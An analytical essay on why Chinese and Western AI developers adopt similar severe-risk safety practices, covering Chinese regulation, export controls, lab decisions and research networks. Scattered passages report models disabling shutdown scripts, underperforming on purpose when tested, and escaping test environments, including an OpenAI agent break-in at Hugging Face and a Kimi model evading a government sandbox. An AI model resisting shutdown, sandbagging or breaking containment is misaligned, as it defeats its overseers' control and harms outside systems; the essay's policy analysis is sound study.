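
China has no general AI law. Legal scholars have drafted several, and *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that two leading groups now want such a law to cover extreme risks. But in April 2026 two articles in state media argued against passing one (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026). An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but gives developers no new duties (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #23*). China's binding rules on generative AI mainly concern content, so we have to look elsewhere for official demands about severe risks.

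#### The safety framework

The most detailed official account of severe risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the internet regulator, and released it on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports.

The first version, from 2024, already included loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the drafters of that version could not rule out a future AI that would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

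Version 3.0 relies less on speculation. TC260 cites reports of models disabling shutdown scripts to finish a task, deliberately doing worse once they detected a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of progress might escape human control. TC260 also calls for work on agreed guidelines for catastrophic risks. A safety researcher at a Western lab would recognise nearly all of this, though perhaps not the risk catalogue's entry on foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips.

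The framework does not bind developers. The Carnegie Endowment described version 2.0 as non-binding but a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulation, and nothing in the announcement of version 3.0 suggests it has more force. The standards may come fairly soon. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, and Concordia AI reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. So in China too, a developer is helping to write the rules that developers may later have to follow.

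The early versions had little visible effect on what companies promised. The first came out in September 2024. Three months later, the AI Industry Alliance's joint commitments barely mentioned loss of control, despite the regulator's concern about it.

#### The ethics committees

The rules on ethics committees are binding, although the government calls them a trial. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them on 2 April 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, reports that they took effect the same day. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they begin, or pay an approved service centre to do the review. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but Concordia AI notes that the final version dropped this phrase.

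Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, and whether people can control and trust the system. According to the blunter summary accompanying CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft, the committees confirm that a technology neither endangers human lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party.

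Some projects need a second review by outside experts. China Electronics News lists three kinds: systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; models that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. The experts have 30 days to respond, and the committee must usually look at the project again at least every six months. None of the categories depends on whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A powerful general-purpose model might need the second review, but probably because it could mobilise public opinion.

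It is too early to say how much the committees will change. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the ministry began with a pilot in selected regions. In spring 2026, official institutes were still planning the standards for risk assessment and reviewers' skills.

#### The benchmarks

In July 2026 an institute under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks, the same number as China's 2025 standard for generative AI, so its designers may well have started from that standard. The announcement does not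 make the tests compulsory, and none of the six dimensions is about weapons or loss of control.

CAICT, under the same ministry, went further in February 2026, when it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its own benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and Concordia AI could not tell when the rest would follow. A Chinese developer that wanted to please the ministry would therefore know much more clearly what was expected of it on content than on catastrophic risks.

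#### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict the export of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. Comments were due by 15 November. The draft is not yet binding, but exporters of specified technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

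The draft has large gaps if the aim is to keep hacking tools away from foreigners. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It would cover a restricted model that a company sends abroad for installation, but not one that foreigners use over the internet. Concordia AI (2026) described the controls as "not the end of open weight". The American government had done nearly the opposite in June by blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at all. Both governments were worried about the same ability in AI models, but they demanded different things of developers.

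Eight days after the draft appeared, the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks it used in later training. Nobody could do that to a three-trillion-parameter model in eight days, so Moonshot must have decided to do it before the draft was public, which makes coercion less likely than the timing suggests.

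Moonshot may have expected export restrictions. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported in July that officials had already met Chinese AI companies to discuss restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. But other motives are plausible. In August an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had got around the controls of a British government test environment, which was bad publicity. The company itself said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it could have held that view without any pressure from Beijing.

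### Which came first

The next table compares the dates on which developers adopted or promised a practice with the dates of the rules that require it.

| Practice | Early adopters | Western rule | Chinese rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023 | EU Code, August 2025; California, January 2026 | None |
| Conditions for withholding a model | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023 | EU Code, August 2025; none in California or New York | None |
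| Responsible staff or committee | OpenAI, 2023; seventeen Chinese companies promised a leader and team, December 2024 | EU Code, August 2025 | Ethics committees, April 2026 |
| Outside testing | Seoul signatories promised it, May 2024 | EU Code, August 2025, with exceptions; Illinois, approved 2026 | Optional |
| Limits on access to hacking ability | Anthropic, April 2026; Moonshot, October 2026 | American limits on foreign access, June 2026 | Draft, October 2026 |

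In every row, at least one developer adopted or promised the practice before a law required it. Coercion therefore cannot explain where these practices came from, unless it includes the threat of a law, which is hard to date. Coercion can explain why companies later adopt a practice they would not have chosen, and why companies that already have it keep it.

Committees are the best example of how government coercion could make Chinese and Western labs alike. The EU Code and the Chinese ethics rules both require a company to say who is responsible for risk, though for partly different reasons. A Chinese lab and a signatory of the Code may therefore set up similar units because two governments independently asked for them. Those units won't necessarily do similar work, since a Chinese ethics committee could spend most of its time on public opinion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

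Coercion explains the list of risks much less well. No binding Chinese rule described here requires developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons or escape human control, so a Chinese lab that names these risks goes further than the law requires. Framework 3.0 may have encouraged DeepSeek to publish its policy, which followed less than three months later. But two earlier versions also contained warnings about loss of control, and DeepSeek published nothing similar in response.

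Shared capability explains the labs' similar concern about hacking at least as well as shared rules do. When Anthropic tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on exploiting software flaws, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, before the American government limited foreign access to the model's successor. Governments and developers in both countries started to worry once they had models that could do real damage, and they might have done so even if neither had paid attention to the other.

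The theory seems to explain the differences between Chinese and American labs better than the similarities. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on China's main AI conference, describes Chinese labs as treating safety largely as a matter of compliance, under regulators who care more about content than about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Such labs would have little reason to publish a safety framework, and most have not. But American developers published theirs before any law required it, so the gap between the two countries is older than the laws that now help maintain it.

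## Do labs copy one another because nobody knows what works?

If law did not start most practices for managing severe risks, something else must have spread them. DiMaggio and Powell would expect labs to copy one another where nobody can reliably tell which methods work.

AI developers face this uncertainty. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, admitted that its danger thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also produced ambiguous results. A company writing its first policy is unlikely to be better than Anthropic at judging whether its models have crossed a danger threshold.

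Uncertainty only makes copying likely, however. To show that copying happened, we need evidence that a developer knew of another's practice and took something from it that the developer probably would not have thought of alone.

### The first three frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In it, the company committed to adopt stricter safeguards if its models became more dangerous. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares the first version of each. *Effective compute* means the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

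| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger scale | One safety level for the whole model | Four grades, from low to critical, for each risk | "Critical capability levels" for each risk |
| Main risks | Weapons of mass destruction; autonomous models | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; persuasion; autonomous models | Biological weapons; hacking; autonomous models; automated AI research |
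| When to test again | At every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | At every twofold rise in effective compute | At every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of further tuning |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | No release above "medium" risk; no further development above "high" | Hold back release or development, or add other protections |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have concluded independently that more dangerous models need stronger safeguards, so their testing schedules are better evidence of copying. All three tied new tests to growth in effective compute, though they chose different multiples and none could have known which was right. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also chose the same three-month interval. OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have copied the structure of Anthropic's policy and rewritten the contents,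 with their own scales and a longer list of risks.

When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, a user called leopold, who mentioned "colleagues" at OpenAI, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and described the policy the team would maintain as "our version of an RSP". So people at OpenAI were already thinking of their policy in Anthropic's terms about a month after Anthropic published its own. But the post was meant to recruit readers who knew what an RSP was, so the phrase may partly have been a convenient explanation.

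Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards, and its page on the policy (2026) describes good risk governance as "exportable". Anthropic counts the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as successes of this plan. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders broadly agree. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, counts eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic and reports that many modelled theirs on the RSP.

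Companies copied safeguards as well as documents. Anthropic developed classifiers to meet its own standard for biological and chemical weapons. These are separate programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since built similar ones for bioweapons. It is harder here to tell whether companies were imitating Anthropic or needed the classifiers anyway, since a company whose chatbot knows a lot of biology has few other ways to keep most users from misusing it.

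Two facts complicate the account that other developers copied Anthropic. Anthropic credited the idea of a responsible scaling policy to the testing organisation now called METR, so later companies could have taken it from there too. Governments were also involved early. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind released its first framework four days before the Seoul commitments. Signatories that published one after the commitments were keeping a promise as well as following an example. Only the first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind can therefore be good evidence of voluntary imitation, and both companies had some government encouragement.

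### ByteDance's new department

In October 2026, Seed, the AI research unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, set up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that Yan Lin leads it, under Seed's head Wu Yonghui, and that its first staff came from ByteDance's Responsible AI and Chat teams. The department will write specifications of how models should behave, train models to follow them, run safety evaluations and monitor risks. An internal email also gave it responsibility for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026).

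The most obvious sign that ByteDance borrowed from OpenAI is the name "Preparedness", a slightly odd word for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had used it for that work since 2023. The jobs also overlap. OpenAI's advertisement *Researcher, Preparedness* describes the team's task as identifying, tracking and preparing for severe risks from frontier models. But ByteDance put alignment training and preparation for severe risks in one department, whereas OpenAI's team is part of a larger safety organisation.

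There is little evidence of copying beyond the name. Seed's stated reason was commercial. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports Seed's argument that safety and alignment will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. Seed is seeking ten researchers for Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. If it hires people who have worked at American labs, they may bring American practices, but that would be the normative mechanism rather than imitation.

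A government signal could also explain the department. ByteDance's subsidiary had promised in December 2024 to appoint a safety leader and a specialised team, and TC260 released its third safety framework a month before the announcement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in September that China's AI regulator had raised loss of control and biological risks. But ByteDance already had a Responsible AI team, which may have been enough to meet that promise. No rule described so far required Seed to offer the new team computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams.

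The hazard had also grown, because developers were giving AI agents more freedom to act online. With so many possible causes, it would be rash to conclude that OpenAI prompted ByteDance to create the department. OpenAI probably influenced the department's name and how ByteDance described its work.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab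 had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview four months earlier, also because of its hacking ability. Both Anthropic and Z.ai gave trusted partners access before the public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. A delay gives defenders time to find and repair some flaws first, but it does not keep the model away from criminals for long.

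Z.ai followed its American rivals closely, comparing GLM-5.3 with their models on two hacking tests. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. These comparisons don't show that Z.ai copied its rivals' safety policies, and it gave its own model's abilities as the reason for the delay.

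The timing suggests that Z.ai may simply have met the same problem later. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. That put Z.ai about four months behind, the same gap as between Anthropic's restriction in April and Z.ai's delay in August. In Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 exploited nearly as many flaws as Mythos Preview. So Z.ai held back its model when it became roughly as dangerous as the one Anthropic had restricted. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training.

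One objection is that Z.ai's behaviour may have changed more than the hazard did. Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June without publicly delaying them for safety, although RANE described that model as almost as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. CAISI's lower estimate weakens this objection, as does GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench, which was more than double GLM-5.2's. Exploiting a flaw is more dangerous than finding it, and most of the new danger lay in exploitation.

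Other things had changed over the summer too. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models since June, and Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* names Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies involved. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change.

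Z.ai therefore had reason to look responsible while officials were deciding what to do. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may adopt a tiered system for open-weight models, and Z.ai's tiers of access would fit well with such a system. But the talks were about restricting foreign access, and a short delay before a worldwide release does little to restrict it. The shared hazard seems to me too strong an explanation to set aside in favour of government pressure or imitation, though Anthropic's example may have suggested how to respond to the hazard.

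### Moonshot's filtered training data

Moonshot responded to the same danger differently, by filtering hacking-related material out of the training of its October model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that the filtered model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. The filtered model still did better than Moonshot's previous model, so the filtering slowed the growth in hacking ability but did not reverse it.

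It is hard to say whom Moonshot might have copied. Anthropic had left the hacking ability in its model and limited who could use it. Moonshot could not limit access after publishing the weights, so it tried to remove some of the ability. The nearest American precedent is probably gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 after filtering some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its training data. If Moonshot borrowed that method, it applied it to hacking instead. But a company that wants to publish weights without spreading hacking ability could easily think of leaving out the relevant training data on its own.

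Moonshot seems to have acted at a lower level of danger than Anthropic did. In July, American and British government institutes tested its earlier model, Kimi K3, on 41 ExploitBench tasks. The model never ran code of its choice on the target system, which is the most serious outcome. With their safeguards off, the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. This seems to count against the idea that similar hazards produce similar responses, but Moonshot had good reason to be more cautious at a given level of ability, because it could never recall its weights. K3.1 Pro was also stronger than the model the institutes had tested.

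The draft export controls came too late to have caused Moonshot's filtering. The private talks began early enough, but Gradient Flow's list of companies, which may be incomplete, does not include Moonshot. A government signal is therefore a somewhat better explanation for Z.ai's delay than for Moonshot's filtering. Imitation is an even weaker explanation for the filtering, because Moonshot chose a different solution from its most prominent rivals.

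### Many companies, different measures

Chinese labs might have copied one another instead. Several adopted safety measures for severe risks within a few months, which Thorbecke describes as a recent break with past practice (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Tencent published an 81-page *system card*, a report on a model's abilities, risks and tests, for its Hy4 model. American developers had already made the format familiar. According to Thorbecke, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.

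These companies acted at about the same time but did different things. Tencent wrote a report, ByteDance reorganised its staff, Moonshot changed its training data and Z.ai changed its release schedule. If they had mainly been copying a successful Chinese rival, their measures should have been more alike, as the first three American and British frameworks were. A common pressure, such as alarming incidents, more capable models or official warnings, explains the timing better. Tencent's card borrows most clearly from a Western form, though it includes outside tests that Tencent would not have needed if it were only copying the form.

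Chinese developers may not admire the companies they might be copying. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) discusses a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI cheaply and openly to everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems. Liu does not speak for DeepSeek, and a company can dislike a rival and still find its safety tests useful. But his post is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's prestige among safety researchers abroad is enough to make Chinese labs follow it.

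### When copying lowers standards

Anthropic hoped that companies would copy one another's safeguards, but companies can also copy competitors that lack them, and several safety frameworks now explicitly allow for this.

Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic broadened its policy's provision for rivals' conduct. In 2023 the provision applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate. Since the February 2026 revision, the company has set a lower baseline for future protection and will adopt stronger measures only if other developers do or if it has a clear lead.

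Holden Karnofsky, who led that revision, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it will first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision warns that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them.

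The reasoning is sensible for a single company. If anyone can already download a model that writes dangerous malware, restricting a similar model does little to protect the public. But suppose one developer releases such a model without safeguards, a second relaxes its restrictions in response, and a third cites both to justify doing the same. Each step adds only a little risk compared with what is already available, but protection across the industry can fall towards the level of its least careful capable member, and open weights make that fall hard to reverse.

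Chinese policies contain similar comparisons. DeepSeek's risk tiers depend on how its models compare with those of other developers. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, which leaves it free to release a more dangerous model once another developer has extended that frontier. These rules could have the same effect as Anthropic's clause even if neither company copied it.

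Much of this is competition rather than the mimetic mechanism. Anthropic knew which safeguards it preferred, but argued that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Imitation under uncertainty is a separate danger. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding the new public reports that Anthropic introduced with it. A company that copied Anthropic's pause commitment without being sure it worked would have little reason to keep it after Anthropic gave it up.

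The revised policy also commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. This could spread good practice, but only if a rival develops better safeguards, shows that they work and keeps them affordable, whereas standards can fall without such proof.

### Do Western labs copy Chinese ones?

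The safety record broadly fits the prediction that newcomers copy famous labs more than famous labs copy newcomers. There is no clear case of a Western developer taking a severe-risk practice from a Chinese one. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not propose a similar staged release of open weights.

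Western labs do respond to Chinese ones in other ways. Shortly after DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models seven months after R1 attracted worldwide attention. R1 influenced how OpenAI releases models, which affects safety, but OpenAI's motive was probably to compete for developers and users.

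Competition from Chinese models can also put pressure on Western developers to relax their safeguards. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after guardrails had stopped American models from helping. American developers who want such customers back have a reason to loosen restrictions for defenders, whether or not they think Z.ai's approach to safety is better.

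Safety practices may have travelled mostly from Western labs to Chinese ones less because of prestige than because Chinese labs published little that Western labs could copy. Thorbecke, writing about Chinese companies, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a published safety report. Tencent's system card and Moonshot's comparison of filtered and unfiltered models give Western developers more to learn from. Moonshot's method would be most useful to companies that have released open weights, such as Meta and Mistral.

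## Does a shared research community make labs alike?

Two labs can adopt the same practice without copying each other if their staff learned it in the same place, which is the normative mechanism. But DiMaggio and Powell noted that professionals rarely get everything they want, because they have to compromise with bosses, clients and regulators outside the profession. A shared research community can therefore make Chinese and Western developers alike only if its members have some influence over what the companies do.

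### Papers, benchmarks and prizes

Chinese and Western safety researchers read each other's work. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes several Chinese projects that build directly on Western ones. Researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory tried to improve Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. A Tsinghua University group and the Chinese company RealAI attacked Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V with manipulated images. ByteDance's Responsible AI team wrote a paper on *unlearning* (removing particular knowledge from a trained model), and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed it among the best of 2023.

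Their benchmarks overlap too. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench includes more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. Tianjin University's OpenEval tests models for power-seeking. But researchers can use the same method to test for different things. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark, for example, combines the usual tests of harmlessness with tests of Chinese values such as harmony.

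Research prizes are probably the evidence most relevant to DiMaggio and Powell's theory. To judge the quality of Chinese safety research, Concordia AI checked whether senior researchers had won best-paper awards at nine leading machine-learning conferences or ranked among the most cited scientists in their field. Eight of the eleven main research groups had someone who met one of these standards. A professor in Beijing who wants a successful career therefore has to impress many of the same reviewers as a professor in California.

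Essays also reach Chinese readers quickly. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "The Adolescence of Technology", about the dangers of advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that an influential account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, published a faithful and earnest summary the next day.

### Careers that cross the border

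Some of the most prominent people in Chinese AI have also worked in the United States. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, taught at Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025, and Tencent later published its American-style system card. There seems to be no public evidence that he asked for the card, and he was known for research on AI agents rather than safety.

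Joint research is common, though most of it is not about safety. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) reports that two state-backed institutes, neither of them Shanghai AI Laboratory, had written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. The foundation, an advocacy group, published the figure to criticise Western universities for working with institutes it links to Chinese state surveillance. Such criticism could make joint research less common.

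Safety training within China may matter more. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) say they run one of the country's largest AI safety communities and that students in its courses often work at AI labs. Such courses are the most direct route by which Western safety ideas could reach the people who train Chinese models. CMLKevin and Sun were seeking money and research partners, so they had a reason to present their network as well connected.

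### Dialogues and go-betweens

Senior scientists from both countries also meet in person at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, convened by the non-profit Safe AI Forum. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, the dialogues had taken place five times since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing, in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its own developers.

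Such meetings were still rare then. Concordia AI counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to spring 2024, and only two focused on the safety of the most advanced models. Another dialogue produced a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. The glossary helps each side understand what the other means, but it does not make them more alike, and China Focus points out that it does not harmonise policy.

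The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives researchers everywhere the same summary of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, led more than 100 experts in writing it, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) summarised it for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai within the month. The report has no signatories and imposes no duties, so a developer that disagrees with it can ignore it.

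Concordia AI carries ideas between China and the West. It contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) alongside researchers from Oxford, MIT and Stanford. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it hosted a forum where Bengio, Zhou Bowen and others discussed open weights and AI that improves itself. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that Concordia AI staff briefed technical employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters three months later. Few other organisations have such access to developers and experts in both China and the United States, but Concordia AI can only try to persuade them.

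#### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has closer ties to the Chinese state. It began in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its history through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

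They found that a small group of Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s. The group gained standing at home when prominent Chinese figures attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and signed an American non-profit's statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its members include Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. They then built an organisation that could join international discussions and still suit Chinese politics.

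CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, with Tsinghua at its centre. The other members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues see this structure as a way for the government to avoid choosing a winner among the institutions.

Britain's institute tests advanced models. In 2025, CnAISDA showed few signs of doing so and mainly represented China abroad. Some of its members do test models, but they check for a wide range of outputs, from help with dangerous chemicals to answers that damage China's image. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of such institutions, notes that the ministry's think tank CAICT also scored models on "public order and morality".

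Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA an example of safety ideas spreading between political systems without a treaty. Their evidence supports this claim for the experts and, to some extent, for the state. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and they describe no company that changed how it releases models because of it. CnAISDA did bring the subject closer to industry in July 2025, when it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

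### The Shanghai framework

The same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the clearest Chinese counterpart to the Western safety frameworks. On the project's page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's safety team, AI45Lab, divides the dangers into four domains: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The next table compares the seven areas the team tests with the main risks in the first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

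| Area tested in Shanghai | What the testers look for | Early Western counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Success in hacking competitions and autonomous attacks | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Biological and chemical | Hazardous knowledge; ability to fix a failing laboratory procedure | All three, though Google DeepMind covered only biological weapons |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in dialogue | OpenAI |
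| Scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Not a separate risk |
| Uncontrolled AI research | AI research and development outside intended control | Google DeepMind |
| Self-replication | Ability and inclination to copy itself | All three, under autonomous models |
| Multi-agent fraud | Collusion and fraud among AI systems in social settings | None |

Five of the seven areas had a counterpart in a Western framework published at least a year earlier. Several Western developers had also begun to cover misalignment or loss of control, which includes scheming. The overlap does not look like a coincidence, but the Shanghai list is not a copy of any one company's. A team that knew the international research well could have assembled it without working from any particular framework, which is what the normative mechanism predicts.

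*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) applies the framework to existing models. For each area, it sets a *red line* (an intolerable threshold) and a *yellow line* (an early warning). A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where routine release and monitoring are enough. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

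Chen and colleagues judge how dangerous a model is by the setting in which it is used, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible. The source might be a criminal, a careless operator or the model's own tendency to undermine control. A model with extensive chemistry knowledge is therefore less worrying if people who would misuse it have no access to it. Western developers also consider who might misuse a model, but their early frameworks were based mainly on what the model could do.

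The framework's most distinctive Chinese idea is the "AI-45° Law". Under this law, development should follow the diagonal on a graph of a model's capability against its safety, so that neither gets far ahead. Nobody has a common unit for safety and capability, so the law is a principle rather than a measurement. It also fits the Chinese government's preference for pursuing development and safety together, which a simple call to slow down would fit less well.

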